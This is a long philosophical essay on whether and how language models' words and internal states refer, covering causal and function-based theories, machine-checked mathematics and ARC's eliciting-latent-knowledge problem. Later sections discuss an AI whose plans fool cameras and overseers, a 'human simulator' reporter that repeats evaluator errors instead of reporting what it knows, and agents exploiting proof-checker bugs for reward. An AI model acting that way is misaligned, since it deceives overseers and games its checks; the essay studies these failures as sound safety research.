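Cappelen and Deutsch's example of an anarchist also applies to this view. The anarchist asks his neighbour about the noise at night and learns that it comes from a newborn called Alpha. He has read Kripke and has trained himself never to intend to use a name as the person he learned it from does. Still, when he says he wishes Alpha wouldn't scream so much, he is talking about the baby.

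He hears the baby himself, which gives him a link to her that does not depend on the name, and the example would be cleaner without this. Cappelen and Deutsch also stipulate that he avoids any behaviour that someone might propose as the mark of deference. If this includes correcting his usage to match other people's, he would never recover from a misunderstanding. If he once mistook the neighbours' dog for Alpha, he would keep calling the dog "Alpha", and it would become doubtful that he was still using their name. The example suggests that a speaker can pick up a name without intending to defer, but it is less convincing about someone who never lets other people correct him.

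Kripke required an intention to preserve reference partly to explain cases like naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon". Cappelen and Deutsch reply that even if giving an old name to a new thing requires an intention, keeping the name's old reference may not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model cannot have the intention needed to borrow reference. But if only renaming requires an intention, a system with no intentions will keep the old reference by default.

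The default applies only if the model is part of the chain of speakers. Cappelen and Deutsch offer no test for this and, following Timothy Williamson, think it is a mistake to expect one. Complex causal relations unite the uses of a word, much as they unite the events in a person's life, and no neat set of conditions captures them. The lack of a test matters little for human speakers, because everyone agrees that they belong to the chain, but it is a more serious gap when the dispute is about whether a machine belongs.

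### The dominant source of the information

Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a more specific causal account for AI systems in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They argue that theories of meaning written for people may include features peculiar to people, and that we should remove these before applying the theories to machines. They propose that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with the idea of a mental file. Lucy, who read about Peano on a web page, adds whatever she learns under his name to a file. The file may contain many falsehoods, but it is about Peano as long as he is the main cause of the information in it.

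The idea comes from Gareth Evans, whose objections to Kripke are covered in *Evans*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Washington. Kripke traced a name back to its first use to name its bearer, and Evans thought this gave that first naming an almost magical power. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it and it became the name of the island. On Evans's account, it now names the island because the island is the dominant source of the beliefs people associate with the name. The important causal link for Evans is between a thing and the information speakers have about it, which comes from the thing.

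This account seems to remove the problem raised by the inversion. If experts never fixed what "arthritis" refers to, its reference doesn't change when a model comes to know more than they do. The disease was the source of the model's information when the model knew less than a medical student, and it can still be the source when the model knows more than the whole profession. When the model and the doctors disagree, they disagree about the same disease, as two biographers can disagree about Napoleon.

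On Evans's account, though, a word's reference can shift if the information speakers associate with it comes from a new source. In one of his examples, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his town, and fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit. The town's elders mistake him for the youth and call him "Turnip". The younger residents pick up the name from the elders, who eventually die. The name now refers to the hermit if the elders passed on little about the youth. If they passed on enough, the youth may remain the dominant source of the younger residents' information, and they would agree, once they knew the facts, that the hermit isn't Turnip.

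The same could happen to a model that learned about arthritis from human text and then studied a million records from a region whose doctors had been mistaking another disease for it. If its earlier information was rich enough, the model's "arthritis" would still refer to arthritis, and it could report that the diagnoses were wrong. If the records outweighed that information, the word might come to refer to the other disease without the model intending it. Superior knowledge would not cause the change, since a model that knew less than the doctors could undergo it too. If neither disease dominated the model's information, the account would not settle which one the word referred to.

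Numbers are a harder case for the account. The number 17 has no causal effects, so it cannot be the source of anyone's information. The University of Washington notes suggest tracing "17" back to the occasion when someone first named the number, an event that did have effects. But that brings back the kind of causal link Evans wanted to replace. This matters here because mathematics offers one of the clearest cases of a model going beyond human knowledge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be about numbers, but a model's information about numbers is caused by human writings, computations and the like.

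### Shared names and causes without representation

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a system cannot have information about Peano unless it encodes that information. Lucy encodes hers in beliefs that involve a concept of Peano. A model, they argue, encodes only relations among tokens, so it has nothing to put in a file about him. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, cites contrary evidence. Researchers studying the internals of trained models have found features that resemble representations of particular entities, and neurons associated with particular pieces of knowledge. Rhee considers this evidence indirect and thinks it supports only the possibility of a limited kind of reference derived from human language.

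Cappelen and Dever could now give a bolder answer. Stone and Stojnić report that in a 2025 book the two defend a "whole hog" view of ChatGPT, on which it has beliefs and desires and means what it says. Beliefs would give the model something to put in a file, but the account of dominant sources was attractive partly because it did not require a model to have attitudes.

A model might not need a file, and its words might instead inherit the dominant source of the same words in its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the problem of shared names for this view. They say that a model has a single vector for the name "Muhammad", though millions of people have that name. There may be no dominant source among so many people, or the source may be a famous boxer. If it is the boxer, then a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

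The problem is less serious if a model's later layers can separate people who share a name, as they separate the senses of an ambiguous word. Rhee observes that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. But the training text may not mention the bank customer at all, so the model may learn about him only from the account records in its prompt. Cappelen and Dever's principle covers only information from training, and would have to include information that a model receives in use as well. With that change, the customer can be the source of the information about his own credit score. The name "Muhammad" might still have no definite reference when there is no helpful context.

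Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that not every effect represents its cause. A sunburn has the sun as its dominant source, but it doesn't refer to the sun. Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with copying offers a partial reply, since a sunburn isn't a copy of anything that already referred to the sun. They consider simple programs that choose each word according to how often it follows the previous few words in a body of text. They argue that the words these programs print can refer without any human supervision, because each word is causally connected to human uses of it.

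This reply works better for words than for sentences. A model that reports a discovery will often have to arrange familiar words into a sentence that nobody has written before, and then it has no original from which to copy the sentence's meaning. Copying may explain why the model's "arthritis" refers to arthritis, but it can't by itself explain why the new sentence makes a claim about the disease.

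### The disease or the talk about it

A harder problem is that a model's information about arthritis has more than one cause. Rhee describes a chain in which things in the world shape human practice, practice shapes language, language shapes the training data, and the data shape the model's parameters. The immediate cause of most text about arthritis is what people believe about it. If every doctor wrongly believed that a certain diet caused arthritis, their textbooks would contain the mistake. If the disease changed and nobody noticed, the textbooks would stay the same. Human belief could therefore seem to be the dominant source of the model's information.

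If so, the model's "arthritis" would refer to something like arthritis as people describe it. The inversion would then return in a worse form, because a model that contradicted the experts would be making a false statement about their opinions rather than a true one about the disease. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar question about Pat, who labels a system's training examples. The system might have learned to detect the property Pat was looking for, or only what Pat thinks has that property.

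A defender can reply that the objection applies equally to people. Luke's information about Peano came from an article, and most of what patients know about arthritis comes from other people's beliefs. If a word always referred to the nearest cause of the speaker's information, Luke would be talking about the opinions of whoever wrote the article. This is a good reply where the public word is concerned. People use "arthritis" for a disease and other expressions for opinions about it, and a model that inherits the word through the chain of speakers inherits that use.

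The reply is less convincing for a model's internal states, which have no comparable history of use among speakers. On a purely causal account, what such a state represents depends on where its information came from. Luke also wanted to learn about Peano, whereas the first stage of a model's training rewards it for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes.

Cappelen and Dever allow the choice of dominant source to depend partly on the interests of the people interpreting the system. A patient wants to know about the disease, while a historian of medicine may want to know what people believed about it. Taking these interests into account would often give the answer a patient wants, but reference would then depend partly on the interests of people who know less than the model, and not on causal history alone.

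They also discuss knowledge maximisation, roughly the principle that the best interpretation of a system is the one on which it knows the most. If a model mostly repeats popular errors, this principle could favour interpreting it as referring to talk about the disease, because it knows a great deal about that talk. The principle is more likely to favour the disease itself if the model has overtaken the experts, because its discoveries are true of the disease but do not match anyone's opinions.

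The defender can also argue that those discoveries may come from observations, which medical text contains alongside theories. A note that a patient's knee was swollen in March, or a record of a blood test, depends on the state of the patient's body as well as on what the doctor believes. A model might find a pattern across thousands of such records that no doctor had noticed. Since nobody believed in the pattern, that belief could not have produced it, but the disease could have. The objection that a model's information comes from human talk is therefore weaker for discoveries that go beyond what the experts know than for claims that only repeat what they say.

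Most models will have information from both discovery and repeated opinion, possibly far more from repeated opinion. The University of Washington notes list "dominant source" among the notions that Evans left vague, and causal history alone does not show how to weigh one source against another. Millière and Buckner suggest that an inherited causal link may not be enough to ground reference unless learning or selection has also given the system functions that involve the world. If training had given an internal state the function of tracking the disease, that would be a reason to think the state is about the disease rather than what people say about it.

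## The view that training and use fix what the model's states are about

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive, while the noise didn't help them survive. Function-based theories of content apply this distinction to internal states that have several causes. A model's state may be caused partly by arthritis and partly by what doctors have written about it. On these theories, the state represents whichever of the two it must track for the model to do what training selected it to do.

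The best-known theory of this kind is teleosemantics, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan set out in 1984. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, explains it with the example of a frog. Suppose a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive by carrying information about flies. The same pattern in today's frogs has the function of carrying that information, and so represents flies. Learning from feedback can also create functions, because it strengthens the states that lead to success.

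A state can be wrong because it can fail to perform its function. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the activity in its brain still represents a fly, and the frog has made a mistake. The state need not be right most of the time. In Millikan's example, a beaver slaps its tail on the water to signal danger, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Even if most slaps are false alarms, they still mean danger, because diving helps the other beavers only when there is danger.

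In the ponds where frogs evolved, flies were food and were also small dark specks. Philosophers have disputed for decades whether the state that makes a frog snap at a fly represents flies, food or specks. Millikan's approach favours food, because a speck that wasn't food did the frog no good. One can apply the same test to a model by asking what had to be true for one of its states to lead to reward.

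### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the internal states of some language models meet two conditions for being about the world. The first is that the states carry information about things in the world, which text can supply indirectly, as it does for people who have only read about enriched uranium. The second is that learning or selection has given the states the function of carrying that information.

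The second condition is needed because resemblance alone cannot fix what a state is about. After a few examples, GPT-3 could give roughly the right numerical codes for colour words whose codes it had not been shown, which suggests that its internal arrangement of colour words resembles that of the colours themselves. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that such mappings are trivial to find. Rhee agrees that a mapping is not enough, but adds that any grounding a language model has must come through relations among words, since human dealings with the world reach it only in that form.

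Richer data would not be enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on recordings of everything people see, hear and do over a lifetime. It would contain far more information about the world than a language model does, but it would still be trained only to continue recordings.

The immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and the text alone determines whether it succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for what they call ultimate functions, which a model performs by predicting tokens but whose success can depend on the world. Their main example is training on human ratings. If raters prefer truthful answers, the model's rewards depend partly on whether its answers match reality, and it acquires the function of producing true statements. A prompt can have a similar effect. A user who gives several correct examples of a task sets a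 standard that the next answer can meet or miss, although any function the model gains this way ends with the conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière find no world-dependent function in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, even though it processes images.

The weak point in this argument is the raters. A model gets as much reward for a false answer that every rater believes as for a true one, whereas an ancestral frog gained nothing from eating a pellet that looked like a fly. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that raters are often right and that the theory allows for frequent error. But a falsehood that raters approve counts as a success in training, unlike a beaver's false alarm, which is a failure by the standard of natural selection.

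Grindrod doubts that models are a source of mental content and applies Millikan's theory to public words instead. On Millikan's account, a word's function is roughly whatever has kept speakers using it and hearers responding to it. The word "gold" in a model's output could have the same function as in human speech because it belongs to the same practice. This is a good account of the word in the output, but it leaves open what the internal state that produces the word represents.

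### One state under three training signals

Suppose three hypothetical models are each trained with a single signal. Each contains a pattern of activity, G, that responds to descriptions of metal samples and makes the model more likely to write that a sample is gold. G behaves the same way in all three models when the descriptions are of ordinary gold rings or ordinary brass.

One model learns only by predicting human text, such as workshop records and old treatises. Training adjusts it whenever it gives too little probability to the author's next word. If a sixteenth-century alchemist wrote that a yellow alloy was gold, G should be active at that point, because "gold" is the word to predict. G therefore has to track what the author would write.

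Another model learns from the approval of present-day raters, who score its answers to questions about the same samples. G therefore has to track what raters would accept. They would reject the alchemist's verdict, so G should stay inactive for that alloy. But G should be active for the batch that every assayer passes as gold despite its different structure, because raters who look at the assayer's certificate will approve of the answer "gold".

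The remaining model is rewarded when its output matches the results of an automated instrument, which measures the structure of each sample with X-rays. The assayers never run this test. G therefore has to be inactive for the unusual batch, whatever the assayers think. It has to track the metal's structure, or at least what the instrument registers.

The theory therefore seems to give G a different content in each model: what people would write, what they would approve, or what is true. This affects what counts as an error. When the text predictor's G is active for the unusual batch, it represents the situation correctly, because assayers would write "gold". If G were inactive because the metal is not gold, it would misrepresent what they would write. G can be right about the metal when every expert is wrong only in the model trained against the instrument.

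Developers usually train a single model with all of these signals, and a state's function may change during training. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly. G might likewise form because it helps to predict assay reports, and survive later training because it helps the model give answers that the instrument confirms. If only recent selection counts, G would come to represent the metal. If the original selection counts too, G may have no definite content for exactly the samples that the experts get wrong.

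### Whether tracking the world serves all three

A defender of the theory can reply that all three signals select for much the same thing, because the best way to predict what people will write, or to win their approval, is to know the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more speculative argument of this form about games. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello, with no built-in knowledge of the board. Researchers found evidence that the model forms an internal record of the position and uses it to predict legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière think learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the next token of a transcript. The function of predicting tokens would then give rise to the function of predicting moves.

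The same could be true of assay reports, since what an assayer writes depends on the sample. A model that represented both the metal's structure and what the assayer's tests would reveal about it could predict the report on an alloy it had never read about, which a memorised list of past reports would not help it do.

This reply is persuasive about much of what models learn, but Othello is a favourable case because every move in a properly played game is legal. Assay reports contain mistakes, and a good predictor has to reproduce them. It might therefore have one state that tracks the metal and another that tracks the assayer's verdict, and the second would determine what it wrote. So the reply gives a reason to think that a text predictor represents the facts, but not to expect it to write them. Training on human approval has a similar effect. The best-scoring policy gives the facts where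 raters can recognise them and the raters' own beliefs elsewhere, so human labels can favour a human simulator.

Training would not always produce a state that tracks the metal, either. If nobody who handled the unusual batch ever recorded anything that set it apart from gold, representing the difference would not improve any prediction. But if a few goldsmiths noted an odd melting point and blamed their thermometers, the difference would have affected the text, and a model that represented it could predict other odd readings. Training on prediction can therefore teach a model things that no expert knows, but only about matters that somehow affected what people wrote down.

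### Training history or present use

Training signals may matter less than the job people now give the model. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that AI systems are artefacts, so their functions can come from the intentions of the people who design, deploy and use them. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict tokens. The abstract calls this a deployment function. If a component of the chatbot contributes to the chatbot's purpose by doing something, then doing that is a deployment function of the component.

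Engineers don't design a neural network's components one by one, and they often don't know what a given component does. Hurshman argued in 2024 that such components therefore cannot get functions from anyone's intentions. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates served that purpose. Similarly, G could have the function of tracking gold because this helps a chatbot answer questions about gold, even if no engineer has ever found G.

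The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit the aims of researchers who look inside models. These researchers mostly want to know how a component helps or hinders the task people use the model for, whatever role it had in training. If an internal state makes a medical chatbot repeat a popular mistake about rashes, they will want to call the state faulty, even though on the training-history account it may have done what training selected it to do.

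But one person might use a model to learn about metals while another uses the same model to forecast what assayers will say. G would then represent the metal in one conversation and the assayers' verdict in the other, with no difference inside the model. This result is tolerable for artefacts in general, since the same stone can be a doorstop or a paperweight, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to find out what the model has already worked out.

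The proposal may not remove the ambiguity either. Suppose G follows the assayers' verdicts. Because the verdicts are usually right, G still helps the chatbot answer questions about gold, and it does so by tracking verdicts. On the abstract's definition, tracking verdicts is then a function of G. The chatbot's purpose explains why its answer about the unusual batch is a failure, but it does not determine whether G misrepresented the metal or represented the verdict correctly and was the wrong state to rely on.

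### A program that checked every step

The gap between what people accept and what is true matters less when neither training nor use depends on human verdicts. Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to this. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a proof counts only if a small program called the kernel accepts it.

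The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude found in 2026 was released only as a formal proof in Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof could be checked without anyone finding the argument convincing. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied on no axioms beyond three standard ones. One independent checker went through about 1.47 million declarations in three and a quarter minutes.

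A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a short spike of bugs discovered earlier that year in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner, who wrote that fast checker, had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. A model trained against a faulty kernel could learn to track what the kernel accepts, much as a model trained on approval can learn to track what raters accept. The Lean and Mathlib communities reduced this risk by running several independent checkers. Two of them also have a formal guarantee that they will never pass an invalid proof if set theory is sound.

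De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. They value proofs because anyone can in principle check one without trusting somebody else. This is a serious point about what mathematicians should want, but it is not evidence against the hypothesis. It does mean that most mathematicians, until they can follow the argument, believe the hypothesis out of epistemic deference to the checkers and the people who ran them.

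### What people had to check

The kernel could confirm that the theorem in the files was true, but not that it was the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it says that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. In ordinary notation, the formal statement in Lean's library, Mathlib, is:

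For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then Re(*s*) = 1/2.

Natural numbers in Lean start from 0, so the condition on −2(*n* + 1) excludes the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there. The condition that *s* ≠ 1 is there in case that value is 0. Without the condition, 1 would then count as a non-trivial zero off the line, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

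Suppose Mathlib had left out this condition, the arbitrary value had been 0, and a model had been trained in mathematics with rewards from the checker. The model could have disproved the statement in a few lines and received full reward. Its internal states would have tracked what followed from the definitions, as training required, but the disproof would have shown nothing about Riemann's hypothesis. On a function-based theory, training against a proof checker makes a model's states about whatever the formal terms define, and people have to make sure that those terms define what mathematicians are talking about.

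In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simpler example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean also accepts a version stated for all natural numbers, including 0, but that version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because a proof could still pass every check.

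Reading the statement is not always enough to find such mistakes. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it. In other cases, the formal theorem may differ from the one in the paper. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still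 need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to trust because it used only Mathlib's definitions. The communities put it in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem. Any definitions Claude introduced in the proof, even misleadingly named ones, therefore could not change what the final theorem meant. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein found that it proved exactly the same statements.

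Mathematicians relied on the model for the proof, but the theorem was about the zeta function because the model relied on their definitions. Claude could have pointed out an error in those definitions if it had found one, but it could not have corrected the error by proving more theorems from them.

### Forecasts and instruments

Outside mathematics, measurements can replace expert judgement. Suppose a model forecasts the overnight low at a weather station, and training compares each forecast with the thermometer's reading. No meteorologist has to agree with the forecast or understand it. Training will strengthen an internal state that improves the forecasts, even if that state picks out a combination of wind and cloud that nobody has named.

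People still have to define what the model is forecasting. American forecasters classify hurricanes by wind speed averaged over one minute, but many other countries average over ten minutes, so a storm can reach a threshold under one standard but not the other. A model trained on one country's records will learn that country's standard. But the definition determines less here than in mathematics, because nobody can deduce tomorrow's wind from it.

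A thermometer also lacks the guarantee that comes with a verified proof checker. If someone builds a car park beside the weather station, the asphalt will hold the day's heat and the thermometer will read high at night. The best-scoring state will then track the thermometer's reading rather than the temperature of the surrounding countryside. Using many instruments helps if they have different faults. A model trained on a hundred stations may do best by representing the wider temperature once and then correcting for each site, which strengthens the argument that tracking the world is the best way to earn a reward. Lean users similarly run several checkers in the hope that they won't share a bug. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may share errors, so adding more of them helps less.

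A single measurement is also less conclusive than a proof. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance of frost and none forms, the forecast may still have been good. Only many such forecasts can show whether frost forms on about 70 per cent of those nights.

Disease names depend on both measurement and judgement. A model can learn to predict whether a knee will swell within six months or how much cartilage a scan will show, and its predictions can be scored against later measurements. But no instrument measures arthritis itself, so somebody has to decide which combinations of swelling, damage and pain count. If the model's answers are scored against doctors' diagnoses, it is again learning what doctors would say. It could then know more than any doctor about what will happen to a patient's joints, even though the training signal for the word "arthritis" came from doctors.

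### Questions with no independent check

Suppose a ship sank centuries ago with no survivors, and nothing is left of the wreck. There is a fact about why it sank, but training can score a model's answer only against what historians have written or would accept. Whether a treatment is worth its side effects is a harder question, because people disagree about the answer and also about whether there is a fact for any internal state to track.

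Even on such questions, a model's states could be about something other than human opinion. A frog's fly detector keeps its function when the frog moves to a pond where no frog has ever hunted. Similarly, suppose training had selected a state for tracking the causes of shipwrecks in cases where divers later examined the wreckage. If the model uses the same state for the lost ship, that state could still represent why the ship sank, and the model could disagree with every historian about it. If the model instead uses a different state, shaped by approval, then that state represents only what historians would accept. The two models might give the same answer in the same words, so telling them apart would require experiments on their internal states.

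## Predicting what people would say versus reporting what the model knows

Suppose one state in a model tracks why a ship sank and another tracks what explanation historians would accept. A developer who wants to know why the ship sank needs the model to answer from the first state. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out but does not show in its output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) how to train a model to report this knowledge when people cannot check the answers.

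### The diamond and the camera

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates its machinery, which is too complicated for a person. The system is built around a predictor, which uses the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system tries out many sequences, people (or a model trained to imitate their judgements) score the predicted videos, and the vault carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

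The best-looking video may not come from the best outcome. One sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a sequence that fooled them all. But the predictor must have taken the screen into account to predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it truthfully answered "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

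To show how a reporter could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayesian network. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. Once some values are known, the rules of probability give the likely values of the others. The person's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. Real models are messier, but the researchers want a training method that works however the model reasons, so a failure in this simple case counts against the method.

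The direct translator starts from the predictor's variables. In the theft example, those variables represent a diamond at certain points inside a bag and a screen at certain points in front of the lens. The translator uses a rule to convert these facts into values of the person's variables, setting the diamond's location to "in a robber's bag". It then answers as the person would if their network had that value, which is that the diamond is gone.

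The human simulator takes only the first video, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor's network. It feeds these into a copy of the person's network to compute what the person would conclude. The video shows a diamond, and the person sees nothing suspicious in the actions, so the simulator outputs the answer that the diamond is on the pedestal. If the reporter works like this, asking it questions is no better than asking the person who watched the video, and the system will still favour plans that fool people.

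If a model takes the meaning of "diamond" from people, the translator's and the simulator's answers are both about the diamond, and the simulator's is false. The translator defers to people only semantically, since it answers in terms of their variables without adopting their opinions. The simulator answers as if it also deferred to them epistemically, although the predictor it draws on has more accurate information.

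### Why human labels cannot separate them

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it questions that people can answer confidently and hope it then answers harder ones honestly. For instance, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people could easily spot any tampering and label what happened.

On a training set of 1,000 such questions with no labelling errors, a simulator that models the labellers perfectly and a translator that is always correct would both score 100 per cent. If the labellers make 20 predictable mistakes, the simulator reproduces them all and still scores 100 per cent, while the translator scores 98 per cent because its correct answers to those 20 questions don't match the labels. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, lower both reporters' scores equally.

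| Errors in the 1,000 labels | Human simulator | Always-correct translator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20 predictable mistakes | 100% | 98% |
| 10 predictable mistakes and 10 random slips | 99% | 98% |
| 20 random slips | 98% | 98% |

The simulator never does worse than the translator, and it does better when there are predictable mistakes. A real translator would do worse than the one in the table, because it would also pass on the predictor's mistakes.

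Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved general versions of both results in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the system's own model of the world, so an honest answer can be false. They first prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that always does as well as possible on the training objective will simulate the evaluator. Their second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such as an engineer who labels every piece of training code correctly but would later miss a subtle bug. A training method that doesn't favor any of several equally capable systems may then still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

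The second theorem shows that a simulator is possible, not that it is likely. Training methods are more likely to produce some systems than others with equal scores, and this might favour honest ones. The theorems also show that the difficulty does not depend on doubt about what words mean, since Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Even if everyone agreed on what "diamond" referred to, training could still produce a reporter that repeated human mistakes about diamonds.

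Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce labelling errors, such as penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and having another AI point out how a label might be mistaken. If these methods removed the 20 mislabelled questions, both reporters would answer the remaining 980 correctly. They would then be tied again, so choosing between them would require something other than their scores.

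### Better and better teachers

Christiano and colleagues develop their ideas as a contest between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible case where it fails. The builder's early proposals replace the labeller with someone who knows more.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer will get the question wrong, while the translator will get it right.

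The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter catches every trick a human operator could have planned, so it does as well in training as the translator. But a superhuman system might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. The thorough observer would miss this, so the reporter would too. Training on the operator's labels has replaced deference to one observer with something like deference to the whole community, which can recognise tricks that many of its members would miss.

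The builder then tries to improve the community's knowledge by having AI assistants help people do science. The assistants might debate one another or divide a problem into parts small enough for people to check. The breaker replies that even if all this works, gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a model's parameters in training, may acquire some knowledge with fewer resources than people would need, even with help. It might cost much less to train a model that predicts how proteins fold than one that can also explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs only slightly more than ordinary training, because otherwise developers will be tempted to use the cheaper and more dangerous system. On that budget, people might never learn everything the predictor knows. A reporter that simulated the best-informed people the budget allowed would pass every test they could set,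 but would still fail to report a theft that depended on knowledge only the predictor had.

The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives this worry some support, but it shows only that explanation can lag behind discovery. The breaker requires a case in which people cannot catch up with a reasonable amount of time and resources.

The builder next proposes training on labels from a person who adopts whatever model of the world predicts best. A speculative method called imitative generalisation searches for the change to the person's network that would most improve their predictions, with some allowance for how plausible people find the change. The person then uses the new network to operate the vault and label the results. If the search works perfectly, the predictor no longer has any advantage in knowledge over the person.

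This time the problem is the person's vocabulary. The best network for predicting video may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict every pixel and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. Similarly, the Mandarin-speaking arthritis specialist knew all about the disease but didn't use the English word, so no one could defer to her use of it. Some philosophers have considered whether speakers might defer to an idealised future community. The third teacher is about as close to such a community as training could come, but might no longer have the words we wanted to ask about.

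The person could study the new network and try to find the diamond in it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe and a video of ourselves walking around in it. They think people might recognise the right correspondence quickly once they had found it, but they cannot yet say how people would know it was right. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

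Better teachers would still be useful in practice. A reporter that simulates very well-informed people is wrong only where those people would be wrong, and there may be few such cases until models become much more capable. Christiano and colleagues object to relying on this method because it could stop working suddenly, once a model's knowledge exceeded what its teachers could understand. How much their counterexamples matter therefore depends on whether developers will train models that far beyond their teachers, and whether the developers would notice in time.

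### Penalties on the wrong reporter

When two reporters give the same answers in training, a developer can still penalise one of them for how it produces those answers. A penalty would also make some labelling errors tolerable. If the simulator's penalty were equal to that for five wrong answers, the translator would still score better if the labels contained three predictable mistakes, but not if they contained 20.

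A penalty on complexity may favor the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to store the person's whole network, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The translator's advantage shrinks as the predictor's network becomes larger and more detailed, because those definitions get longer while the person's network stays the same size.

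Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to the number of live cells around them. In their example, the inhabitants of this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and have names for objects that move or flicker in familiar ways, while the predictor tracks every cell. A reporter that translates must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A reporter that simulates the inhabitants needs only their rules for how objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a penalty on complexity will favour the simulator.

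A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The simulator has to repeat the person's reasoning for each question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator may need to read many of them. The simulator would take longer if the training questions required very hard inferences from the person's network, but some hard problems, such as decoding an encrypted message, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly designed set of questions could give the translator the advantage.

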